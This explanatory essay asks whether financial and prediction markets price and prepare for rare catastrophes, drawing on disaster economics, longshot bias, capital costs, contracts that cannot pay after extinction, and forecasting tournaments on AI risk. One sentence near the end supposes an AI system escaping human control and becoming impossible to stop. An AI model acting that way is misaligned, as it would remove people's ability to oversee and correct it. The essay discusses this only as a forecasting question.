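# Do markets and private investors price and prepare for rare catastrophes?

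## What does it mean for a market to price or prepare for a catastrophe?

Economists use "rare disaster" to mean an event that is unlikely in any given year and destroys a large part of what people earn or own. Wars and depressions are the standard examples, though earthquakes and epidemics can also qualify. In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, Barro (2006) counted 60 falls in output per person of 15% or more across 35 countries during that century, which implies a chance of about 1.7% per country per year. The largest falls, in Germany and Greece around the Second World War, reached 64%.

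Investors can price a rare catastrophe before it strikes by trading claims whose value depends on it, so that the prices of those claims reflect some estimate of its probability. They can prepare for it by paying for things that make it less likely or easier to live through, such as a flood wall or a vaccine factory that stands idle in ordinary years. A market can price a danger without preparing for it.

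### Either can happen without the other

Bets on hurricanes price a catastrophe without preparing for it. *The Business of Betting on Natural Disasters* (Helhoski and VanderKnyff, 2026) describes weather betting on Kalshi and Polymarket, two prediction markets (exchanges where people bet on future events). In August 2026, Helhoski and VanderKnyff found more than 100 active weather markets on Kalshi and roughly 500 on Polymarket. In their example, a contract that pays out if a Category 4 hurricane makes landfall trades at 30 cents, which they interpret as a chance of about 30%.

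Even if that figure is exactly right, the bet doesn't pay for a shelter or a pump. The buyer gains 70 cents from the seller if the storm comes ashore, and the seller keeps the buyer's 30 cents if it stays at sea. A city could act on the price, but it would have to find the money elsewhere. The historian Jamie Pietruska, whom Helhoski and VanderKnyff interviewed, worries that argument over the morality of these bets distracts from discussion of the weakening of government science and emergency management.

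People can also prepare for a catastrophe without a market price for its risk. Barro includes asteroid collisions in his list of possible economic disasters. The B612 Foundation, a non-profit that two astronauts and two scientists set up in 2002, spends donors' money on ways to find asteroids that could hit the Earth. Its founders had no market price for asteroid risk and relied on astronomers' estimates instead.

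### The instruments

An event contract, such as the hurricane bet, pays a fixed sum (usually $1) if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. The contract specifies the event, which makes it attractive to anyone who wants to infer a probability from a market price.

A put option is a right to sell something at a fixed price on or before a set date. Suppose a share index stands at 100 and a put lets its holder sell at 70. If the index ends at 90, the put is worthless, and if it ends at 50, the put is worth 20. Traders call such a put "out-of-the-money" because it pays only after a large fall. *Disasters Implied by Equity Index Options* (Backus, Chernov and Martin, 2011) describes a put as a "bet on low returns". It uses options because disasters are too rare for history alone to show how likely and how large they are. Option prices exist even for outcomes that have not occurred. However,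 a put's payout depends on the size of the fall and not its cause, so a war and a banking crisis that cut share prices equally would bring its holder the same money.

The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. A disaster triggers no payment here, but fear of one that people expect to survive lowers the rate by making them want to save more and hold safer assets. In Barro's rare-disaster model, a 1.7% annual chance of disaster cuts the expected real return on government bills from 12.7% to 3.5%. Many other things also move interest rates, so a change in them is weak evidence of any one danger.

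An insurance customer pays a premium, and the insurer covers a specified loss. An insurer that fears too many claims at once can pass part of the risk to investors through a catastrophe bond. The investors put up, for example, $100 million, which is held in safe assets, and they receive interest above the safe rate. If a named disaster meets the bond's conditions, the insurer takes the money. Otherwise, the investors get it back at the end of the bond's term. The bond's expected loss is the average yearly loss that a model predicts, as a share of the sum insured, so a 2% yearly chance of losing everything is an expected loss of 2%.

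Insurance and catastrophe bonds involve some pricing and some preparation. They have a price, and they put money in place before a storm so that families can rebuild afterward. The money does not prevent storm damage, but an insurer that charges less for a stronger roof gives the owner a reason to build one.

### Why a 1% disaster can cost 7 cents

Reading a contract price of 30 cents as a 30% chance of the event requires several assumptions. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) lists them: traders are indifferent to risk and start from the same beliefs, trading is competitive with enough volume, and there are no fees. For disasters, assuming that traders are indifferent to risk causes the largest error.

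Suppose everyone knows there is a 1% chance that a disaster will cut everyone's consumption by 40% within the year, and that consumption will otherwise stay the same. An extra dollar matters more to people after such a loss, and economists express how much more with a coefficient of relative risk aversion. If the coefficient is 4, a fall in consumption to 0.6 of its usual level multiplies the value of an extra dollar by 0.6^-4, or about 7.7. Barro reports that finance researchers usually put the coefficient between 2 and 5, and he uses 3 or 4.

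A contract that pays $1 in the disaster is therefore worth 0.01 × 7.7, or 7.7 cents. One correction remains. A dollar that arrives for certain at the end of the year is itself worth more than a dollar here, because it might arrive in the disaster: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 7.7 comes to about 1.07. Relative to that safe dollar, the contract costs 7.2 cents. The general rule, which Backus and colleagues write out in symbols, is:

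risk-neutral probability = real probability × value of a dollar in that event ÷ price of a safe dollar

The risk-neutral probability is the probability that the price would imply if traders did not mind risk. In the example it is about 7%, while the real probability is 1%. *Toward Black Scholes for Prediction Markets* (2025) uses the term for the prices of event contracts.

Both sides of this trade are acting sensibly. The buyer knowingly pays 7 cents for a contract that returns 1 cent on average, much as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they get back on average. The seller earns about 6 cents on average for agreeing to pay out a dollar when the seller is poor too. Those 6 cents are a risk premium, the extra expected return that investors demand for a position that loses value in bad times.

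The gap depends heavily on how bad the disaster is. The table applies the same arithmetic to the 40% case and to the smallest and largest falls in Barro's count, treating each as a fall in consumption with a real chance of 1%.

| Fall in consumption | Price, coefficient of 2 | Coefficient of 3 | Coefficient of 4 | Coefficient of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.4 cents | 1.6 cents | 1.9 cents | 2.2 cents |
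| 40% | 2.7 cents | 4.5 cents | 7.2 cents | 11.5 cents |
| 64% | 7.2 cents | 17.8 cents | 37.6 cents | 62.6 cents |

A contract with the same 1% chance of paying out might instead depend on an event that has no bearing on the economy, such as an outsider winning a song contest. A dollar is worth the same to traders whoever wins, so the contract costs about 1 cent. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) models this case formally by assuming that the event affects traders' wealth only through the bet, which removes any reason to use the contract as insurance. If traders also have logarithmic utility (a common form of risk aversion, with a coefficient of 1) and their beliefs are unrelated to their wealth, the price exactly equals the average of their beliefs.

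Their paper responds to Manski (2004), who questioned in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* why such a price should be read as a probability. Manski assumed that traders care only about their average winnings and therefore stake everything they have. Under that assumption, a price of 33 cents marks the 67th percentile of traders' beliefs, which may be far from the average. Wolfers and Zitzewitz find that under more ordinary attitudes to risk, the price is usually close to the average belief. But the gap is widest for prices near zero or $1, and contracts on rare events trade near zero. Longshot bias, the tendency of contracts on unlikely events to cost more than their winning frequency justifies, can raise the price further.

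### The efficient-market claim

In the example everyone knew that the chance was 1%, but real traders have to find out. The best-known argument that they will comes from the economist Eugene Fama, who in 1970 called a market efficient if its prices "fully reflect" available information. *Eugene Fama* (Cochrane 2013) explains that when there is a sign that an asset will be worth more later, traders compete to buy it now and bid up its price until it reflects the news. Cochrane and Moskowitz derive this from competition, fairly free entry and cheap information.

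Market efficiency is a narrower claim than its name suggests. Cochrane points out that an efficient market can crash, as long as nobody could have predicted the crash, and that it can have very badly regulated banks. Even if Fama were entirely right about pricing, that would not show whether markets prepare for catastrophes.

The claim is also hard to test. In Walker's interview *Eugene Fama*, Fama says that nobody can tell whether prices reflect all available information without first taking a stance on what the price should be. He calls this the joint hypothesis problem, and the 7-cent contract is an example. Its price of 7.2 cents could be an error, or it could reflect a 1% chance if traders have a risk-aversion coefficient of 4, a 2.7% chance if the coefficient is 2, or a 7.2% chance if traders do not mind risk.

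Repeated events would help to separate these readings. Econlib notes that soccer betting allows a simplified test of the efficient-market claim, and thousands of matches a year soon show whether the odds were accurate. Rare disasters happen too seldom for such a check. Suppose traders act on a yearly chance of 0.5% when the true chance is 2%. The probability of 30 years without a disaster is then 0.98^30, or about 55%, so the fourfold error would more likely than not go unexposed for a whole career. If the same probabilities applied to each day instead, the error would show within a year or so, because the event would happen about seven times a year instead of the expected two.

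People who sell protection against a disaster may look like the best investors until it happens. Andrew Lo of MIT illustrated this with an imaginary fund, Capital Decimation Partners, which only sold put options on American shares. From 1992 to 1999 it would have turned $100 million into $2.7 billion, with a gain every year. According to Econbrowser, such a record can look very impressive as long as the improbable event doesn't happen. Clients who judge managers by ten good years will tend to move money from those who buy disaster protection to those who sell it cheaply.

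Investors can also overestimate the risk of disaster. *Learning with Rare Disasters* (Wachter and Zhu, 2024) models investors who cannot observe the chance of disaster and have to infer it from events. After a disaster, these investors raise their estimate, and they can rationally go on believing for years that the risk is high when it is low. Their prices may well contain all the available information, but there is very little of it. Researchers who study those prices face the same shortage. In *Measuring the "Dark Matter" in Asset Pricing Models*, Chen, Dou and Kogan (2017) complain that some models depend on quantities that are hard to measure directly, and that defenders of these models cite their success in explaining prices as support for the assumed values. There are therefore good reasons to trust a market's estimate least when the event is rare, but they don't show whether a given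 price is too high or too low.

### Three classes of catastrophe

How much a price can reveal, and what kind of preparation makes sense, depends on who is left to pay and to collect.

*Local disasters* are those whose losses insurers can spread widely. A hurricane may ruin a stretch of coast but destroy only a small share of the wealth of investors worldwide. A dollar is worth nearly the same to those investors whether or not the storm hits, so in principle the price of protection can stay close to the expected loss plus the insurer's costs.

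*Economy-wide disasters*, such as the one in the 7-cent example, hit everyone at once. Barro's three global cases are the two world wars and the Great Depression. Insurance can still move losses from one person to another, but no outsider is rich enough to absorb them, and only physical preparation, not a claim on money, can increase the total food or fuel that remains. In Barro's model, with a risk-aversion coefficient above 1, a higher chance of global disaster raises share prices relative to earnings, because households everywhere want to hold more assets against an uncertain future. A higher chance of disaster in a single country that trades freely in world markets lowers that country's share prices.

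In this class of catastrophe, investors may not be paid what they are owed. The average real return on government bills was 7.5% a year in the Great Depression cases for which Barro has data, but -18% a year in those from the Second World War. He estimates that 25 of his 60 contractions came with partial default on government bills, mostly through inflation that reduced their real value.

That doubt is greatest for *existential catastrophes*, meaning human extinction or any collapse from which humanity cannot recover. Researchers discuss engineered pandemics and advanced AI as possible causes. After extinction there is no one to pay or collect, and after a permanent collapse there may be survivors but no working court or currency. A contract that pays out on such an event is therefore worth almost nothing to its buyer even if the event is likely, so a low price is not evidence that the event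 is unlikely. Preparation is still valuable, because a measure that prevents the catastrophe benefits everyone who would have died in it.

The same kind of event can fall into different classes. A pandemic might close one region's ports, shrink the world's output, or, in the extreme case, leave nobody to trade.

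## How accurate are prediction markets on events with a chance of a few per cent?

Disasters are too rare to test whether prediction markets price them accurately, but cheap contracts on ordinary events, such as the weather or the Oscars, close every day. If prices are accurate probabilities, about 3 in 100 of the contracts that cost 3 cents should pay out their $1.

### Cheap contracts on Kalshi

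Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, made this count for Kalshi from its opening in 2021 to April 2025. They gathered 46,282 contracts on 12,403 events, and kept only those that stayed open for at least 24 hours and had at least $1,000 of trading. For each one they recorded the last price before closing and, where they could, earlier prices at 24-hour intervals, up to ten days back. Every trade has a buyer of Yes, who wins if the event happens, and a buyer of No, who wins if it doesn't. Counting both sides gave 313,972 prices, a third of which were 10 cents or less.

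Events with higher prices happened more often, and the average error shrank as closing approached. But people who bought contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. This pattern is called longshot bias. At low prices, a small error in the probability can produce large percentage losses. For example, if a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its price is only 2 points too high, but its buyers lose 40% of their money on average.

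Fees explain little of the 60% loss. In those years Kalshi charged a fee to takers, who accept posted offers, but not to makers, who post them. The fee was 7% × price × (1 − price), or about 0.2 cents on a 3-cent contract, which would raise a buyer's loss from 60% to about 63%. Makers lost money on cheap contracts even without a fee, though less than takers did.

Whole-cent pricing may contribute more to losses on the least likely events. Kalshi's lowest price is 1 cent, so a contract on an event with a 0.2% chance can't trade at its fair value of 0.2 cents, and anyone who buys it for 1 cent loses 80% on average. At 3 cents, rounding to the nearest cent changes the price by at most half a cent. Bürgi and colleagues describe the whole-cent rule but leave it out of their model, so how much of the losses it causes is unknown.

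Their model's main explanation is that traders overestimate small chances. Its traders disagree, and their average belief lies between the true probability and 50%. The model fits the data well when that average has moved about 9% of the way toward 50%. This turns a true chance of 1% into an average belief of 5.4%, which is a large error for a rare event, though Bürgi and colleagues call the bias modest. Without the bias, the model predicts that makers profit most on cheap contracts, which is the reverse of what happened. The model assumes that traders care only about expected profit, so it can't distinguish someone who knowingly overpays for the thrill of a longshot from someone who misjudges the odds.

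It is unclear whether the bias is shrinking. Bürgi and colleagues measure it with a slope that would be zero if prices were unbiased. The slope fell from 0.048 in 2024 to 0.021 in the first months of 2025, which they read as some evidence of improvement. But it was also low in 2022, at 0.023, and then rose for two years. The bias persists even in the most heavily traded fifth of contracts, where the slope was 0.032. Professional investors may not find the bias worth correcting, because the median contract attracted only $8,982 in total.

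### The cost of tied-up capital

The Kalshi prices come from the last ten days of trading, when traders lose almost no interest by tying up their money. At 4% a year, 97 cents earns about a tenth of a cent in ten days. On a contract that runs for a year or more, the lost interest can be larger than the probability the contract is supposed to measure.

Suppose the contract costs 3 cents and closes in a year, and a trader is certain that the event won't happen. She can bet against it by buying No for 97 cents. The exchange keeps her money until the contract settles and then pays her $1, so she earns 3 cents, or 3.1%. Government bills at 4% would earn her 3.9 cents on the same money, so she doesn't make the bet, although she knows the price of Yes is too high. Betting against the event only matches the return on bills once the price of Yes reaches about 3.8 cents.

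The table gives this break-even price for other cases. It assumes a safe rate of 4%, no interest from the exchange, no fees and a trader who doesn't mind risk.

| True chance | 1 month to settlement | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3 cents | 3.8 cents | 7.5 cents | 17.8 cents |
| 1% | 1.3 cents | 4.8 cents | 8.5 cents | 18.6 cents |
| 3% | 3.3 cents | 6.7 cents | 10.3 cents | 20.3 cents |

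Buyers of Yes also have to wait for the contract to settle. A trader who knows that the chance is 1% would pay just under 1 cent for a Yes contract that settles in a year, and would bet against it only above 4.8 cents. Between those prices she doesn't trade, and people with other beliefs or motives set the price.

Antweiler (2012), in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, explains why the price of a contract on an unlikely event tends to end up too high, and Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, sets out and extends the argument. At a price of 3 cents, a buyer of Yes ties up 3 cents and a buyer of No ties up 97. If the price is 1 cent too low, the buyer of Yes can expect a return of 33%, but if it is 1 cent too high, the buyer of No can expect only about 1%. Small errors therefore attract buyers of Yes but not buyers of No. The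 price ends up too close to 50 cents, and the error is larger the longer traders must wait for the outcome.

Page and Clemen (2013) found this pattern in more than 500,000 transactions across 1,787 markets on Intrade, an exchange that has since closed. Prices were fairly accurate close to expiry, but more than 100 days before it, prices of 20 and 80 cents were off by 4.7 to 10.9 points. Those figures can't be applied to a 3-cent contract, which can be overpriced by at most 3 points. Distant events are also harder to forecast, so some of the error may come from missing information.

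Maresca tried to separate the two causes with a simulation. Each market had ten traders, all run by OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2, and each trader started with $10,000. The true chance of the event was 5% or 95%. The traders didn't know which, but each saw 200 random draws made with the true probability. They traded for ten rounds and could put their remaining cash into a safe asset or a risky one. Some markets settled after four days and others after two years, but the information was the same in both.

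Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model predicts that an event with a true chance of 5% and a two-year wait will be priced at about 11 cents, roughly 6 points too high. The AI traders' prices were much closer to the true chance, with an average error of 2.0 cents in the four-day markets and 2.8 cents in the two-year markets. The longer wait therefore added only 0.72 points of error (the published averages are rounded). When Maresca used the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell instead of the last trade, the added error fell to 0.40 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

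This simulation is weak evidence about human markets. Its traders had 200 unbiased draws from the true probability, which nobody has for an event such as a war. Maresca also dropped the most cautious traders after pilot runs because they rarely took part, and those traders are the most easily put off by a better return elsewhere. Earlier research that Maresca cites found that markets of AI traders keep prices nearer to fair value than human markets do. More importantly, the cost of capital discourages people from correcting a price that someone else has pushed up, but hardly anyone in this simulation pushed prices up, because the traders had no reason to overpay for Yes.

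Exchanges can reduce the cost by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi began in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, at rates of about 3.25% and 4% when Maresca wrote. If the trader in the one-year example earns 3.25% on her No contract while bills pay 4%, her break-even price falls from 3.8 cents to about 0.7 cents. In the simulation, interest cut the added error by 83%, from 0.72 to 0.12 points. It also raised the share of wealth that traders put into the two-year market from 17% to 62%, compared with 75% in the four-day market. Maresca could not test the effect on real two-year contracts because the exchanges had not paid interest for long enough.

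### The return of Jesus Christ

Polymarket offered a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, report that "No" shares traded at around 96 cents for months. Read as a probability, that price implies about a 4% chance of his return, more than twice the yearly chance of an economic disaster in Barro's count.

They explain the price with a simple formula:

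price = probability × discount for waiting

If No is certain to win, a price of 96 cents is a 4% discount on its $1 payout. A trader who put $1,000 into No at that price would earn about 4.2%, but only after leaving the money on the exchange for most of a year. On Polymarket, a dollar creates one Yes share and one No share, so their prices add up to about a dollar. Yes would therefore cost about 4 cents even if every trader thought it was worthless.

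Someone still has to buy Yes. A few buyers may expect the Second Coming, and others may find the bet funny. Buyers can also profit even if it doesn't happen. If holders of No later want cash for another bet, they may sell at 95 cents, and anyone who bought Yes at 4 cents can then sell it for 5.

The discount shrinks as settlement gets closer, so the price of Yes should fall even without any news. At a 4% rate, the floor on that price is 3.8 cents with a year to go, 1.9 cents with six months and 0.3 cents with one month. A reader who took the price for a probability would think the danger had halved over the first six months.

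Gebele and Matthes looked for the same discount across Polymarket. They used markets that were listed by the end of 2025, lasted at least two weeks, and had one side priced at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row. Adjusting for the discount shrank the link between time remaining and underpricing of these near-certain outcomes by 48% to 88%. But they had excluded markets where the price later reversed sharply because the unlikely outcome began to look likely. They acknowledge that any real doubt left in the sample makes the estimated discount too large. It is harder to separate the discount from fear in the price of a contract on a real danger.

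### Differences by subject and horizon

Other research on Polymarket suggests that tied-up capital explains only part of the longshot bias. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) uses 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026 to compare markets where traders can reuse some of the money behind their No positions with markets where they can't. Longshot buyers didn't lose less where money was easier to reuse, as they should have if the cost of capital were the main cause of the bias. Gebele and Matthes did find smaller discounts on near-certain contracts in such markets, so the cost seems to be real, but it doesn't seem to account for most of longshot buyers' losses. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also found losses in markets with no reported fees and among traders at every level of experience.

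The size of those losses depends on how the returns are averaged. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19% when every dollar counted equally, though that estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero. They lost 6% when every contract counted equally. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe grouped related contracts, such as those on each candidate in one election, and counted every group equally, these purchases made a 4% profit. The next table applies each average return to a 3-cent contract.

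| Exchange and method | Average return on cheap contracts | Implied chance at 3 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, last ten days, prices counted equally | below −60% | under 1.2% |
| Polymarket, dollars counted equally | −19% | 2.4% |
| Polymarket, contracts counted equally | −6% | 2.8% |
| Polymarket, groups counted equally | +4% | 3.1% |

These figures average all contracts priced up to about 10 cents, so the figure at 3 cents could be different. Results also vary by subject. On Polymarket, longshots lost money in politics and cryptocurrency by both main methods (weighting contracts equally or dollars equally) and made money in sports.

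*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to compare the accuracy of prices across subjects and horizons (the time left before a market closes). The measure is a slope, which is 1 when prices match how often events happen, above 1 when prices are too close to 50 cents, and below 1 when they are too extreme. On Kalshi, the slope averaged 0.99 in the last hour before closing and 1.32 more than a month before. Political prices were too close to 50 cents at almost every horizon. Le estimates that a political contract that costs 70 cents a week before closing has a chance of about 83%. Weather prices were too extreme in the last two days.

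Le left out prices below 5 cents, so the study doesn't test a 3-cent contract. At 5 cents, the same slope-only calculation gives a chance of about 0.6% for a Kalshi political contract with more than a month to run, and about 12% for a weather contract in its last hour. Neither figure is reliable, because the calculation drops part of Le's formula and uses one slope for every price from 5 to 95 cents. Still, they show how much the chance implied by a low price could vary with the subject and the time left.

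Studies of a single topic, such as sports, also find that accuracy changes over a contract's life. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) reports that the price of a single sports bet behaves like a probability in the middle of the contract's life, but not in its final minutes. It also reports that the price of a parlay, a bundle of bets that pays only if all of them win, does not behave like a probability.

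*Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) found that daily temperature contracts priced at 10 cents or less were about 0.9 points too expensive 48 hours before the day's peak. A few hours before the peak, they were slightly too cheap. Qiu and Qiu then tested betting against longshots 30 to 48 hours ahead, using prices from July 2026. This strategy won 97.8% of 11,924 bets but lost 0.13% before fees because each win earned so little. The study is small and covers one month of such bets, but it suggests that even traders who know about the bias may have no profitable way to remove it.

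### Reading a 3-cent price

A 3-cent price is good evidence that the people trading the contract don't think the chance is 20%. Anyone who did could expect to multiply their money almost seven times, and could start with very little. The price is much weaker evidence that the chance is 3% rather than 0.5%. If a contract has a year to run and traders earn no interest on the money they put up, it could trade at 3 cents even if the event were impossible. For an economy-wide disaster, the risk premium can also raise the price, and temperature and sports contracts can't be used to estimate by how much.

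Most of these effects make a cheap contract too expensive, so a price of 3 cents is usually better read as a rough upper limit on the probability than as an estimate of it. This limit doesn't hold if buyers doubt they could collect, as they might with a contract on a nuclear detonation. It is also of little use for long-running contracts, such as some on AI, because five years without interest raises the lowest likely price to about 18 cents.

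Changes in price avoid part of this problem. The cost of waiting a year barely changes from one day to the next, and people's taste for longshots probably doesn't change much either, so they are unlikely to explain an overnight rise from 3 cents to 6. The rise may also understate the increase in the implied chance. If the cost of waiting accounted for 2.5 cents of both prices, the implied chance rose sevenfold, from 0.5% to 3.5%, while the price only doubled. Kalshi prices became more accurate as closing approached, which gives some support for trusting such movements.

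A change in price can still mislead, because one buyer can move a thin market. In a Kalshi inflation contract that Bürgi and colleagues use as an example, only $33.60 of Yes was available at the best price. A move from 3 cents to 4 on one small trade is very weak evidence that the event has become more likely. The evidence is stronger if the rise lasts for days and survives heavy trading, unless traders are selling No across many markets to raise cash for another bet. A contract on something impossible, such as the Second Coming, provides a check if it has the same settlement date and is on the same exchange. If its price has also risen by 3 cents, the cause is probably the traders' need for cash.

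## Can people trade on a catastrophe that would prevent payment?

A contract that pays out if humans go extinct is worthless to its buyer because nobody could collect. Smaller disasters cause a milder form of the same problem. A nuclear war, for example, might leave many survivors but close the exchange or ruin the currency.

Leaving aside the risk premium and the cost of tying up money, the most that a buyer should pay is:

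price = probability × chance of collecting × value of a dollar afterwards

The table applies this to disasters that all have a 10% chance of happening.

| After the disaster | Chance of collecting | Value of a dollar | Highest sensible price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange and currency work normally | 100% | $1.00 | 10 cents |
| Half of the winners collect | 50% | $1.00 | 5 cents |
| Half collect, and goods cost five times as much | 50% | $0.20 | 1 cent |
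| One winner in 100 collects, and goods cost five times as much | 1% | $0.20 | 0.02 cents |
| Nobody survives | 0% | $0 | 0 cents |

For extinction, the problem also affects people who bet against the event. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 50% chance that everyone will die this year. If she buys No for 97 cents and humanity survives, she receives $1. If everyone dies, she loses 97 cents that would have been useless to her anyway. Compared with keeping the cash until the end of the year, she can only gain, so she bets against the event she fears. A sceptic would make the same bet, so an observer could learn almost nothing from the price about what either of them believes. The price of Yes might stay a few cents above zero only because No buyers have to tie up their money, as they did with the Second Coming.

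In a disaster that most people survive, the risk premium raises the contract's price, while doubt about payment lowers it. The contract in the earlier example was worth 7.7 cents although it had only a 1% chance of winning. If winners had only a 13% chance of collecting, it would be worth 1 cent. That price would match the true probability, but only because the two effects, each a large source of error, cancelled out.

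### Tickets to a refuge

*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* describes the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion of using refuge tickets, which are claims to a place in a shelter from the disaster. A place in a shelter is most valuable when money has stopped working.

Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening this year, the shelter would save its occupants half the time, and a buyer would pay $1 million for certain rescue. The buyer would then value a ticket at 0.01 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $5,000. An observer who knows only that price can't infer the 1%, because buyers would pay the same if they thought the disaster had a 5% chance of happening and the shelter had a 10% chance of saving them. Changes in price would be more informative. If the price rose to $10,000 while the shelter and the buyers' wealth stayed the same, that would suggest the perceived risk had doubled.

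Unlike event contracts, tickets could also pay for some preparation, because the operator could use the proceeds to build the shelter. But buyers would have to trust the operator to let them in, and the price would reflect only disasters that a shelter can withstand. It would fall if people became convinced that a danger would kill everyone, including those inside.

### Loans that only survivors repay

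Another solution is to pay the believer first. Suppose a sceptic lends a believer $100 for ten years, and the believer repays her only if the world survives. She could earn 4% a year on government bills, so she wants at least $148 back. The believer would normally accept those terms, but because he sees a 30% chance that the world will end before he has to repay, he should be willing to promise up to $148 ÷ 0.7, or about $211. At $200, the deal makes sense for him only if he puts that chance above 26%.

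The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a bet like this in 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. The stakes are so small that the terms are weak evidence of what either man would accept in a larger bet.

The problem with larger loans is that the believer gains only by spending the money before the world ends. If he invests the $100 in bills instead, he has $148 to set against a $200 debt if the world survives, and nothing useful if it doesn't. The sceptic would be lending to someone who plans to have nothing left, so she would charge more in case he couldn't repay. An observer could easily mistake that extra charge for fear of extinction. Believers with savings can spend their own money and don't need the loan. Ordinary borrowers also repay only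 if the world survives, which is why some economists look for fear of extinction in interest rates.

### Near misses and the traders who are never wrong

*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* discusses futarchy, Hanson's proposal to choose policies by betting on their results. It treats collecting winnings as a smaller problem than correcting mistaken traders. Traders who greatly overestimate an existential risk gradually lose money on their bets, but those who underestimate it lose nothing until the catastrophe happens, and perhaps not even then.

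Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance each year and a contract on it costs 1 cent. A trader who knows the true chance spends 5% of her wealth on the contract every year. If the exchange would pay, this is a good bet on average. But she will more likely than not go 30 years without seeing the catastrophe, which would leave her with about a fifth of her wealth. The people who sold her the contracts, perhaps because they thought the catastrophe was impossible, would then have her money and more influence over the next price.

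*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* therefore proposes contracts on smaller, recurring events that people survive. Its examples include a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war involving a nuclear power, and the rate of nuclear or biotech accidents. If such an event has a 20% chance each year, it will happen about six times in 30 years. Over that time, traders who sold contracts on it at 2 cents or bought them at 60 cents would lose money.

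Near-miss contracts would probably give good estimates of how often near misses happen. Using those to estimate the chance of the catastrophe itself is much easier for asteroids than for wars. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often large ones occur. Nobody has a comparable rule for wars. If market prices imply a 10% yearly chance of a conventional war between nuclear powers, the yearly risk that such a war destroys civilisation is 1% if one in ten would do so, but 0.01% if one in a thousand would. Trading can't settle which figure is right, because a contract on whether such a war would destroy civilisation couldn't pay out if it did.

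People also disagree about whether near misses would precede an AI catastrophe. Some expect smaller failures first, while others think the first system to escape human control could be impossible to stop.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A forecasting tournament avoids the payment problem by rewarding people before anyone knows the outcome. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 forecasters. About half were experts, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. Over four stages, they worked in teams, revised their forecasts and wrote explanations, and FRI gave prizes for good ones.

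FRI couldn't wait until 2050 or 2100 to score the long-range answers, so it used reciprocal scoring. Forecasters also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored best. The method is based on the assumption that careful thought brings people nearer to the truth, so the best way to predict other careful people's answers is to think carefully too.

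Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives these median forecasts. "Catastrophe" means AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
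| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters' estimate, and for 2030 it is 200 times as high. Months of discussion changed few minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, higher than that of an AI catastrophe, but put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at only 0.074%.

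Forecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower risk estimates. Among AI experts, the top fifth (only five people) gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100. Superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with the group.

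Some of the short-range questions had been settled by 2025. One asked when an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. FRI reported that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across this question and three about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

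Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters' extinction forecast depended partly on when they expected advanced AI to arrive. In a survey after the tournament, their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AI capable of cheaply replacing human labour, or of an equally profound change, would exist by 2070. Their underestimate of AI progress is a reason to think their extinction figure was too low, but it doesn't establish that 3% is right, because someone who predicts test scores well may still predict extinction badly.

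### Should governments use these probabilities?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that policymakers should not rely on forecasts of human extinction from AI. Forecasters normally justify a probability with similar past events, as car insurers do, or with a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. Human extinction from AI has no close precedent, and there is no reliable theory for predicting it. The forecasts also vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

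A good track record doesn't solve this. The essay compares two hypothetical forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. For an event with a one-in-a-million chance, her forecast would be 10,000 times too high. Yet under logarithmic scoring, a common way to grade forecasts, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts for the other forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better. A forecaster who says 0% for an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Someone who is unsure therefore has a reason to give a figure at the high end of their range.

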